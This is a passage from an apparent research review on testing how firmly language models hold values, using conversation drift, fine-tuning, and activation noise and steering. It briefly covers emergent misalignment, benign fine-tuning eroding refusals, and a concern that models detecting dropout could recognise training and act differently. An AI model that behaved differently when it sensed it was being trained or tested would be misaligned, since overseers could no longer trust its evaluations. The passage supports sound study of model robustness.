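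The first turn may also be unusual. In *Model vs. User* (2026), models expressed their favoured values most strongly in their first reply and more mildly as the conversation went on, even when nobody was steering them. A single-turn test would therefore overestimate the margin that remains ten turns later. A model's own confidence is also a poor guide to how firmly it holds a position. *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (2025) examined 1,180 conversations with models that could search the web, and GPT-4o-mini's average confidence stayed above 85% even when it switched sides within a conversation.

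A tester could measure drift directly with the copying method that Ding and colleagues used. They could put the same value questions several times each to copies of a conversation after 1, 10 and 50 turns, then compare how often the answers flip with how often they flip when the questions are reworded in a fresh chat. The test would need to include emotional and philosophical conversations, because a model may keep its values through 50 turns of debugging but not through 10 turns with someone in distress.

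## Fine-tuning as a test of how firmly values are held

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects carry over into every later conversation, whereas a long conversation can pull a model away from its usual character only within that conversation. Companies also routinely fine-tune finished models for their own purposes. A value that holds when a prompt is reworded but disappears after a little further training is not very firm.

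### Training as a measured dose

In a fine-tuning test, a tester records a model's choices, trains a copy on a fixed amount of data and asks the copy the same questions. The strength of the training depends on the number of examples, the number of passes over them and the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. A value may hold after 100 examples and change after 10,000, so the result means little unless the tester also reports these three settings.

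The content of the fine-tuning data also matters. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes models that had learned compassion for animals earlier in training. Further training on helpfulness left their compassion scores well below those of the untrained base model, while training on code left their scores about the same as the base model's.

Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found this in 84 of 138 fine-tuned models. To measure how training on arguments against a value affects that value, a tester therefore needs to compare the model with a second copy trained on the same amount of unrelated text.

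### How stances move during training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through the training that turns a base model into an assistant. At regular intervals they put 550 questions to each model, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and collected five replies per question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each reply supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Averaging over a topic gives v_t(s), the model's probability of taking stance s at step t. The team then defined two measures for the stretch of training from t to t′:

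drift magnitude = v_t′(s) − v_t(s),

drift time = (steps until v(s) is within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value) / (total steps).

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. When Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38. The drift time was 0.09, so the share was close to its peak before a tenth of the way through training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, hardly changed the neutral share but raised support for immigration by 0.15. These shifts match the training data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive, although both datasets were made mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

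Drift time is informative only when the drift is large, because a stance that barely moves is near its extreme from the start. The magnitude of the drift is an average over 50 questions, so opposite movements on different questions can cancel out.

The second stage was preference training, in which a model sees pairs of replies and learns to favour the one that raters preferred. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage rarely changes the stances set by the first. Their conclusion is fair for abortion, where support rose by 0.05 to 0.11 depending on the algorithm. It is less convincing for climate change, where support rose by 0.20 with one algorithm and 0.27 with another, larger shifts than training on Alpaca had produced on immigration.

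The team also found that most of the shifts were small because the preferred and rejected replies in the standard datasets took nearly the same stances and differed mainly in style. So the researchers had another model write one supportive and one opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive reply was the preferred one, an algorithm called DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53. Another algorithm, PPO, left it unchanged with the same data because PPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Lowering the penalty allowed more drift. A stance that doesn't change during preference training is therefore not necessarily a firm value, since the data may not have favoured a different stance, or the algorithm may have held it in place.

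### The elasticity theory

If a small dataset can set a model's stances so quickly, another small dataset might remove them just as quickly. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, gave a theoretical reason to expect this. The argument has four steps:

1. Predicting text and compressing it are the same task. An ideal code spends −log₂ p bits on a text with probability p, so a model that predicts a text well can store it briefly.
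2. A model has limited capacity and has to compress all its training data together. Each dataset influences the result in proportion to its size.
3. The data from pre-training, the first and longest stage, vastly outweigh the data used for alignment, the later training meant to give a model good values.
4. When a small third dataset arrives, the fit to both earlier sets gets worse, but not equally.

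If k is the size of the pre-training data divided by the size of the alignment data, the theorem states that, up to a constant factor,

rate of loss on the alignment data = k × rate of loss on the pre-training data.

If a model had a thousand times as much pre-training data as alignment data, its fit to the alignment data would deteriorate about a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the smaller dataset is the softer spring and stretches more when the pair is pulled.

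The theorem concerns a model that compresses all three datasets together, but in practice fine-tuning comes last. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and Ji and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their theory.

Resistance, one of the researchers' two predictions, means that a pre-trained model tends to keep its original behaviour, so alignment should be harder to add than to remove. To test this, they saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the replies of earlier ones and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier replies gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one case the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. This is indirect evidence, since the loss also depends on how predictable the target replies are.

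The further alignment training moves a model, the faster the model moves back when later training pushes the other way, an effect called rebound. Researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models trained on the most safe or positive examples scored best at first, but their scores then fell faster and ended lower than those of the other models. Scores also fell faster at first in larger models and in those with more pre-training.

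Rebound is a problem for anyone who judges firmness by prompts. Longer training towards a value should make a model's answers more uniform, so the value would look firmer when prompts are reworded. If Ji and colleagues are right, training against that value would also remove it faster.

### Later work on rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that rebound works in both directions. Models that had learned to behave badly returned to normal after a few steps of training on harmless data, just as safe models became unsafe. They returned quickly no matter how long the first round of training had lasted, which doesn't fit the prediction that deeper training speeds up the return.

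Their theory explains why a model's starting point matters. For a single choice, it reduces to

change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × push,

where p is the probability of the aligned reply and the push is a small change in log-odds. As in Thurstone's model, the same push moves a near-tie further than a lopsided choice. But part of the push comes from the model's own distribution and grows as the model becomes more one-sided, so a lopsided choice also meets a stronger push back towards the middle.

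Models also lost safety faster when they had learned it from replies in a fixed template than when they had learned it from replies in many styles, even when the second round of training consisted of unrelated instructions. The experiments used fairly small models and limited data, and Huang and colleagues present the results as consistent with the theory, not as direct measurements of its forces.

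Some of the apparent speed of reversal may come from superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in reply length mostly explained why a handful of good examples seemed to erase bad behaviour almost at once. When the researchers equalised the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of bad and good behaviour.

Huang and colleagues also report a result that elasticity doesn't explain. They trained models towards a behaviour, reversed it until the scores were back near the original level, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first round had been, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. Two models can therefore give the same answers to every question even though one needs much less training to change.

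### How deeply a model holds an implanted belief

Because matching answers can hide such differences, a tester needs more than one sign of depth. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed a set of tests for beliefs. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). Then they tested three properties:

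- **Generality:** does the model use the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget?
- **Robustness:** does it keep the belief when told that its training included something false, or through four turns of debate with another model?
- **Internal representation:** do its activations for the false fact resemble those for facts it learned in the ordinary way?

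The team compared three ways of implanting a fact. A persuasive prompt did well on generality but failed on robustness, because the model often gave up the belief when challenged. Editing the weights directly did poorly on all three tests. The third method fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents that presented the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. This often produced beliefs that passed all three tests, except where the claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

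These are beliefs, not values, and the difference matters most for robustness. An opponent can refute a claim about gravity by pointing to other facts the model knows, but there may be no facts that refute a preference for loyalty over fairness. Generality applies to values more easily, since a model that has learned to value privacy should protect it when designing a database as well as when answering a questionnaire.

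### Reading a narrow fine-tune through margins

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, also begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured the early stages of this change in Qwen2.5-14B and attributed the change to a persona direction already present in the model.

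Each of his test questions has one bad answer and one good answer of similar length, both fixed beforehand. The margin is

M = average over questions of [ log p(bad answer) − log p(good answer) ].

If M rises from −20 to −14, the bad answers become about 400 times as likely relative to the good ones, but the model will still almost never write them. The margin can therefore show a change that isn't visible in the model's replies.

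The replies were a poor guide. In earlier research, models trained on insecure code became broadly harmful, while models trained on the same code presented as teaching material mostly did not. In Nadaf's runs, a judge model rated 1.8% to 5.2% of replies as misaligned after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version, the opposite of the expected order. The judge used only about ten distinct scores, so small differences in rates depended heavily on how often it gave one particular score.

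Before any training, Nadaf also calculated how far the first update would shift the margin on each group of questions. This predicted shift correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margin actually moved over up to 375 training steps. The insecure code had a larger predicted shift than the educational version in 69% of the groups, but the difference was only about 7% of the shift they shared, and ordinary chat data had a larger predicted shift than either. As Nadaf acknowledges, the forecast mostly identified questions on which the margin moves easily under any training. That ease of movement is close to what firmness means here, so the result is more useful for measuring firmness than for explaining misalignment. However, it comes from a single model and from fixed answers that the model might never produce itself.

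### Tiny changes during pre-training

Much smaller changes to the weights can also alter a model's answers. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) copied a small model partway through pre-training and changed the weights of one copy by a nominal 0.00001. They then trained both copies for 200 more steps on the same data in the same order.

When they did this at step 2,000, the two copies gave different answers to 28 of 200 questions about everyday physics, but both scored 56.0% because the flips cancelled out, as they did in some of the compressed models. When they did it at step 4,000, no answers changed. Liu and colleagues attribute the flips to near-ties, which a tiny change can reverse while hardly affecting the average loss.

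A score of 56% on two-option questions is barely better than guessing, so this model probably gave both options similar probabilities on many of them. In a model about twenty times as large, an average of 0.2% to 1.5% of answers changed, depending on the test and the length of the extra training. The effect on a finished model's values could be even smaller. Even so, two training runs that differ only by chance can produce different answers to close questions, so a tester should repeat the fine-tuning several times before attributing a changed answer to the data.

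Sensitivity to a random nudge may also differ from sensitivity to fine-tuning. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the sensitive checkpoints came earlier in training than the stable ones. But *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that, in small models, the same fine-tuning did more damage after longer pre-training.

### Whether fine-tuning makes answers steadier

Fine-tuning can also change how much a model's answers depend on wording. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, had models judge whether a passage answers a search query, using ten wordings of the instruction. He measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of their performance scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) across the wordings. Each model then trained on the task with one of two fixed instructions, A or B:

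| Model | Before training | After training with A | After training with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Training made the two smaller models much steadier. In the 8B model, neither change was statistically reliable on its own, but the difference between the two instructions was. On a second task, the 8B model seemed to become more sensitive after training when Choi scored the answers it wrote, but not when he compared the probabilities it gave to the two labels.

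Wider margins are one likely cause of the steadier answers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning of a very small model increased its confidence and reduced accidental token changes by 22%. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that fine-tuned models were more stable than their base versions when prompts changed. Both studies concern task performance, and answers to value questions may behave differently, as they did when Moore and colleagues compared the base and finished versions of Llama 3.

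Comparisons before and after training are also hard to interpret because training may change a model's confidence in general. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that fine-tuning tends to make scores based on probabilities overconfident and scores based on agreement between answers underconfident. If a model's margin on a value question doubles after training, the model may hold the value more firmly, or it may have become more confident about everything.

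### Whether flips before training predict change after it

Testing a model with prompts takes far less compute than fine-tuning it. If the answers that change when questions are reworded were also the ones that change under fine-tuning, prompt tests could replace fine-tuning tests. No published study appears to have directly tested whether this overlap exists for values.

The closest study is *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which compares models that end up with similar political preferences after different courses of training. It measures how often their preferences flip under interventions at the time of use, such as prompts, and under changes to the weights, such as further training on the opposing group's majority answers. Stability at the time of use depended mainly on the preference a model acquired in its first stage of training, while stability under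 changes to the weights depended on whether later stages had altered that preference. A model could therefore be stable under one kind of intervention and unstable under the other.

Arithmetic gives some reason to expect a link, at least for small doses. Suppose that training shifts the log-odds of each choice by a random amount, with an average of zero. The table gives the chance that the model's usual answer reverses:

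| Standard deviation of the shift | Usual answer in 57% of runs | Usual answer in 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (small dose) | 38% | 0.1% |
| 5 (large dose) | 48% | 27% |

After a small amount of fine-tuning, nearly all the choices that reverse are ones where the model was close to evenly split, which are also the ones that flip most easily when the question is reworded. After a large amount, how strongly the model originally favored an option matters much less. Real training also affects some questions more than others, so a strong preference on a subject close to the training data may reverse while a near-tie on a distant subject stays the same.

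Research on how models forget facts supports both halves of this argument. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats a fact as forgotten when training shifts the scores of competing answers by more than the fact's earlier margin. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) shows that correcting one answer partly carries over to others and can flip them, and uses scores recorded before the update to forecast which ones will flip. But the size of the shift is hard to predict. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) tracked the margins of individual facts, and five predictions of forgetting based on a simple local model failed on new data.

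Similarity to the training data may predict the effects of fine-tuning better than sensitivity to prompts does. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before training to measure how close 822 ordinary prompts were to a set of harmful training data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the model's reply tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The team grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20 and reported the result from the best layer, so the correlation for single prompts would be weaker. Even so, a tester who claims that changes in a model's choices across prompts predict the effects of training would have to show that they improve on predictions from this distance alone.

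Research on inoculation prompting does connect a model's response to prompts with the effect of training. In this method, developers add an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait during training, then remove it afterwards, so that the model is less likely to show the trait by default. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a small experiment in which how strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training predicted how training with that instruction would affect the trait, though with several exceptions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also cites evidence that stronger instructions work better. However, these prompts ask for a trait outright, and a model that readily obeys them may still keep its choices when a tester merely rewords a question.

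Some proposals already assume that a value that resists prompts also needs more training to change. Zhang and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, recommend prompts for changing values that shift easily, fine-tuning for more resistant ones and new pre-training for the most ingrained. This ranking places all values on a single scale of firmness, but the political preferences in the October 2026 study suggest there are at least two scales.

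Wording still affects a model's behaviour after fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight questions, the harmfulness scores of their fine-tuned models varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 on average, and distance from the training data hardly predicted which versions would score worst. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that behaviour that training seemed to have suppressed returned most strongly under prompts whose activations resembled those of the training prompt. A tester who asks only the original questions after fine-tuning could therefore conclude that a value had survived, or that an unwanted behaviour had gone, when another wording would show the opposite.

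## Disturbing the model's internal activity

A tester can also alter some of a model's activations while it runs, without rewording the prompt or fine-tuning the weights, and check whether the model still makes the same choice.

Such a test avoids disputes about wording because the question never changes. Nobody has to decide whether a tip from a contact is as tempting as one from a reliable source. However, it is hard to work out what a change in the model's choice means. If a person changes their mind after a blow to the head, it is less obvious what we learn about their opinion than if they change it when we reword a question.

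### Dropout, noise and steering

Dropout sets each activation to zero with probability p and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p), so that their sum stays the same on average. Random noise adds a separate number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to each activation. Steering changes the activations h to h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α is the dose. The direction might be the Assistant Axis, or the difference between a model's average activations on two kinds of text. The tester can raise p, σ or α until the model's choice flips.

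A simplified example shows what dropout detects. Suppose that a model's log-odds of choosing A are the sum of contributions c from separate units. Dropout leaves the average of this sum unchanged and gives it a variance of

p/(1 − p) × (sum of c² over all units).

One model might reach log-odds of 2 in favour of A through 200 units that contribute 0.01 each, and another through one unit that contributes 6 and one that contributes −4. Without dropout, both choose A in 88% of runs. When dropout removes each unit with probability 0.1, the first model's log-odds vary by only about 0.05, so it continues to favour A. The second model switches to favouring B whenever it loses the 6 and keeps the −4, which happens 9% of the time. The effect of dropout therefore depends on how widely a network spreads the support for a choice, even when two models make that choice equally often.

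Steering pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction, while noise pushes them in a random one. In a layer with 2,048 activations, a random push typically has about 1/45 of the effect of an equally large push in the most sensitive direction (45 is roughly the square root of 2,048). A choice can therefore stay the same under a lot of random noise and still flip after a small push in a sensitive direction.

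### Fifty damaged copies of a model

Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, used dropout to test a simple preference in 19 kinds of open model. The prompt described three options worth 5, 10 and 20 points. The team measured the probability that a model assigned to the word "best" after the name of each option, using all 36 arrangements of names and values. They counted a model as preferring higher value if this probability correlated with the number of points at 0.3 or above. They repeated the test with the word "worst", which should give the opposite pattern.

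The team then used dropout to make 50 perturbed copies of each model. They called a preference brittle if the original model had it but the copies lost it. Few models had the preference. Solar and Mistral had it, and their copies kept it. Gemma and Llama-2 also had it, and their answers to "best" and "worst" agreed, but the preference was brittle in both. Checking only the two wordings would not have distinguished these four models.

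Gemma and Llama-2 could have been more brittle than Solar and Mistral without holding the preference for points more weakly. Similarly, a small brain injury can leave a person unable to recognise faces even if they recognised them well before. Roberts and colleagues suggest that Solar and Mistral were less brittle because of sliding-window attention, which limits how far back in the text each layer can look, but they describe this reasoning as inconclusive. If it is right, the difference comes from how the networks store information, and the preference may have been just as strong in all four models.

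Brittleness also didn't carry over from one preference to another. In a later experiment, the models had to decide whether to use an air conditioner they shared with a roommate. Each roommate would be tempted to use it, but both would be better off if neither did. Llama-2's copies strongly preferred to cooperate, although they had lost the preference for more points. Gemma's copies had no clear preference. These models are long out of date, and wanting 20 points rather than 5 is hardly a moral value, so the study is most useful for its method.

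### Scaling the dose

The size of activations varies greatly between models and between layers. If one network's activations are ten times as large as another's, and the weights applied to them are a tenth as large, the two networks compute the same answers. But it takes ten times as much noise to disturb the first network to the same degree.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, deal with this by expressing a push as a share of the activations' normal size:

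ρ = α / r̄,

where r̄ is the average length of the layer's list of activations, measured on 10,000 web documents. If that length is 50, a push of 5 gives ρ = 0.1. The team kept ρ between −0.2 and 0.2. Within that range, the 11 models they checked lost at most 2.25 percentage points on a general knowledge test when steered along the main directions. At −0.4, one model lost 5.2.

One study used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find a direction for each foundation, the researchers took a model's average activations on about 200 short scenarios and subtracted its average for contrasting scenarios. They then shifted the activations of 14 models along these directions and measured how the models' answers to a moral questionnaire changed. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose or fell in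 proportion to the shift.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a push towards care moved the care score nearly six times as far as an equal push towards authority moved the authority score. The authority score's resistance seems to have come from the choice of direction, not from a much firmer attitude to authority. Yu and colleagues also steered the model using directions built from ten narrower features, and the authority score then moved noticeably too. They found these features with a separate network that breaks activations into simpler parts.

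These results also don't measure how large a push it takes to flip a choice. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the base model into an assistant raised the slope of the response from 0.41 to 1.42. Even at the higher slope, the largest push (ρ = 0.2) moves the average answer by only about 0.28 on a five-point scale.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, gives an example of how unscaled noise can mislead. He trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations and judge whether a sentence has a certain moral content or is neutral. He then added noise to the activations of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, until a probe's accuracy fell below 60%. The lowest noise level that did this is the critical noise, which he averaged over the model's layers:

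| What the probe detects | Critical noise | Critical noise after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| A single moral foundation | 5.02 | 10.0 |
| Any dilemma between two foundations | 3.81 | 10.0 |
| A dilemma between two particular foundations | 3.55 | 9.31 |

When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the activations, the differences in robustness between finer and coarser moral distinctions nearly vanished, and he does not claim that the distinctions differ in robustness. Without scaling, the model seemed to encode the finer distinctions less robustly. The dilemmas used to test them were short narratives, which produced smaller activations than the plain statements about single foundations, so the same noise disturbed them more. The distinctions might still differ in robustness, because two of the three scores reached 10, the highest level in the test.

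He also could not rank the foundations themselves. Before scaling, the critical noise was 4.81 for care and 5.50 for sanctity, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, running from 3.5 to 8.0 for care and from 3.6 to 8.6 for sanctity. Even a clear ranking would have described what the probes could read, not what the model favours. A model might represent loyalty very robustly and still choose fairness over loyalty every time.

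### Escape noise and confidence

Critical noise does not always rise with confidence, although one might expect a model that is surer of its answer to need more noise to change it. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, found this in image classifiers. They define escape noise as the lowest noise level at which a network gives its original answer in no more than half of the runs. As they trained a network to sort photographs into ten classes, its average confidence rose steadily, but its average escape noise hardly changed.

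This can happen because a network can become more confident by enlarging all its scores. If the gap between two answers doubles from 1 to 2, the probability of the favoured answer rises from 73% to 88%. But the effect of noise on that gap also doubles, so it takes the same amount of noise to change the answer. Escape noise might therefore help a tester judge whether a wider margin after fine-tuning reflects more than a general rise in confidence.

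The finding is about averages over the course of training. Within a single trained network, more confident answers may still be harder to change, and language models may behave differently from image classifiers.

Ren and colleagues also compared internal noise with noise added to the images, which is the closest they came to comparing internal tests with prompt tests. Under both kinds of noise, answers for typical images were more stable than answers for unusual ones. When the team trained networks on data with more and more random labels, escape noise fell steadily when the noise was internal but showed no consistent pattern when it was in the images.

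Very strong noise creates a different problem. The team proved that, in networks of the type they analysed, the answer eventually stops depending on the input and reflects only the network's own biases. Similarly, a language model that tends to answer A when in doubt might answer A to everything under heavy noise, so every choice that was originally A would look firmly held. Testers can check for this by repeating the test with the options reversed.

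### Steering towards rival ethical theories

A steering direction may not do what its name suggests. The main results from Yu's team measure each direction's effect only on the score for its own moral foundation, so they don't show how much steering towards care also changes the score for authority. Xu and Sun (2026) tested for this in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* by comparing Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, with act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces.

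For each theory, they took a model's activations under an instruction to apply that theory and subtracted its activations under a neutral instruction. They added the resulting vectors to three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights while the models answered moral dilemmas. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for its use of each theory. Write K(u) for the Kantian score under the utilitarian vector, and likewise for the other combinations. Then

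specificity = ½ × [ (K(k) − K(u)) + (U(u) − U(k)) ].

If both vectors raise both scores by 0.3, the specificity is zero, even though each vector appears to work when a tester checks only the score for that vector's own theory.

Asking for a theory in the prompt separated the two scores by three quarters of a point to a full point, but the vectors hardly separated them. In every configuration of the main experiment, the specificity was below 1/12, the smallest difference that Xu and Sun considered useful. At the higher dose, between a twentieth and a third of the paired replies were identical word for word. Most of each vector seems to have represented a general request to apply some ethical theory, and the part that distinguished the two theories made up only 5% to 8% of its squared length.

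The method can work, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone pulled replies in different directions when applied more strongly. Larger pushes along only the part that distinguishes the two theories also produced up to 40% of the effect of prompting before the replies deteriorated. But the scores measure a reply's reasoning, not its verdict, so they don't show whether either theory's vector would reverse a decision.

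The dose alone is therefore not enough to measure firmness. If a utilitarian vector makes a model break a promise it would otherwise have kept, utilitarian considerations may have outweighed the model's respect for promises. But if an equal dose of the Kantian vector has the same effect, something that the two vectors share changed the choice. Xu and Sun recommend this comparison for any claim that a model holds a particular value.

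### Models that notice the noise

A model may also react to the disturbance itself. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed eight open models two sentences and disturbed the activations for one of them. When asked which sentence it was, every model reached at least about 80% accuracy at some strength of disturbance, and most reached 100%.

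In a harder version, the models were given one sentence and had to answer whether anyone had disturbed it. When nobody had, they answered yes at most 12.6% of the time. At the highest noise level tested, most of them answered yes at least 95.9% of the time. They still usually answered no when asked whether an English sentence was in French, so the noise wasn't simply making them answer yes to any question.

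The strongest noise that a model failed to notice ranged from 0.001 for Mistral Small 24B to 0.14 for Seed-OSS-36B, which is another reason to scale the dose for each model. Fornasiere and colleagues also found the level above which each model began to fail at simple questions. Between these two levels, a model can detect the noise and still answer competently. A fragility test would normally use this range, because stronger noise damages everything the model does. So when a choice changes during the test, the model may be reacting to the noise it has detected.

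Fornasiere and colleagues raise a related worry that a model could recognise from dropout that it is being trained, and behave differently as a result. They didn't test whether noticing a disturbance changes a model's choices about values, and their models reported disturbances only when asked directly. A tester could look for such an effect by gradually increasing the noise. If choices suddenly began to flip often at the level where the model began to detect the noise, that detection would be a plausible cause.

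### From internal fragility to weakly held values

The best argument for internal tests is that a rewording can affect a choice only by changing the model's activations. For this reason, Ren and colleagues describe noise in the input as a special case of noise in the activations. If a choice survived every possible internal change up to a certain size, it would also survive every rewording that changed the activations by less than that.

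But nobody can try every possible change, and random noise is a poor substitute. It rarely points in the few directions that most affect a choice, so a choice could withstand heavy noise and still flip when a company's name in the prompt changes. Noise can also produce activations that no prompt would, and a choice that changes under those could still hold under every wording a user might try.

A model's fragility under dropout may also come from its training. Many recent language models are trained without dropout, and according to their technical reports, none of the eight models in the noise experiment was trained with either disturbance. Training without dropout does less to make a network spread information over many units, so its choices may be fragile regardless of which values lie behind them.

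Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, offer some indirect evidence that a model is easier to sway when its reasoning is unstable. They had models reason about moral scenarios in four steps and labelled each step with the ethical theory it relied on most. That theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, and unstable reasoning was 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasive attacks. However, they measured instability in the models' written reasoning rather than in their internal activity, and closely balanced questions could cause both the switching and the susceptibility.

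In the same study, steering widened the gap in accuracy between consistent and inconsistent reasoning in Qwen2.5-72B but removed it in Llama-3.3-70B, so results from one model may not hold for another.

### Ranking the same values both ways

Internal fragility would be much more convincing evidence of weakly held values if internal tests and prompt tests ranked the same values in a similar order. None of the experiments above ranks a set of values both ways. An experiment that did might use 200 questions, 20 on each of ten values. For each question, the tester would record the model's original log-odds, how far they move across 20 rewordings, and how much scaled noise it takes to flip the choice in a quarter of runs. A threshold of one half might never be reached, because heavy noise tends to produce an even split between two options. Running the same tests on factual questions with similar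 log-odds would show how much of the fragility is specific to values.

Some agreement between the rankings is almost certain, because near-ties flip easily under any disturbance. If each measure has a correlation of 0.7 with the original log-odds and the two are otherwise unrelated, they will still correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The tester should therefore remove the part that the log-odds explain, using the partial correlation

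(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

where r is the correlation between the two measures, and a and b are their correlations with the log-odds. If r is 0.49, the result is zero. If r is 0.7, the result is 0.41, and the two tests agree about something more than near-ties.

Unreliable measurements would have the opposite effect and hide real agreement. If the rewording measure has a reliability of 0.8 and the noise measure 0.5, even perfect agreement between the underlying quantities would give a correlation of only √(0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.63. Having few items also makes the correlation imprecise. With ten values, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.86, which is too wide to show whether the measures agree. With 200 separate questions, the interval is 0.39 to 0.60, or somewhat wider if questions on the same value give similar results.

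If the two rankings still disagreed after these corrections, the tester would need a third kind of change to decide between them, such as a new narrator, a different task or a fixed amount of fine-tuning. The ranking that better predicts which choices flip under those changes is the better measure of firmness. If the noise ranking did not improve predictions based on log-odds and rewordings, it would be safer to treat internal fragility as a fact about how the network stores a choice than as a measure of firmness.

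## When an unchanging answer is not a firm value

A language model can repeat a choice for reasons that have little to do with how much it values the outcome. It may be following a rule that gives the same answer however the question is worded, or it may have missed what changed. A low flip rate can therefore be as misleading as a high one.

### Answers that come from a calculation

When Mikaelson and colleagues offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or a smaller sure amount, three of the four leading models hardly changed their answers at all. Claude Opus 5 was the exception. The table shows how far each model's indifference point moved, in tokens, so larger numbers mean less stability:

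| What varied | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeats) | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.312 |
| Rewritten prompts | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0.860 |
| Added sentences | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.907 |
| Order of options | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 |
| Sure amounts together or apart | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.459 |
| Answer format | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0.431 |

The figures for rewritten prompts and added sentences exclude the fifth of versions that varied most, so a figure of zero doesn't mean no version had any effect.

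Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the other three models are steady because they calculate the gamble's expected value (its average payoff over many plays), which is 10 tokens. A model that compares 10 with the sure amount will make the same choice under any wording. GPT-5.6's indifference point of 9.49 fits this, because a model that gambles against a sure 9 tokens but accepts a sure 10 will have a measured indifference point of about 9.5. The test can also miss small shifts because the sure amount changes in steps of one token. If a rewording moved a model's threshold from 9.1 to 9.9, the model would still gamble against 9 and accept 10, and the measured change would be zero.

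The history of OpenAI's models supports the suspicion. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, and the answers became more stable over the same period. Earlier models also came closer to 10 when they saw all the sure amounts at once or reasoned in writing, both of which make the calculation easier. In realistic scenarios, most older models worked out the expected value too, but they more often let the details of the story overrule it. Among choices that followed the higher expected value, the share of replies that never discussed the scenario was 35% for GPT-4o and 93% for GPT-5.6. (A model's written explanation may not reveal what actually decided its choice, as the paper acknowledges.)

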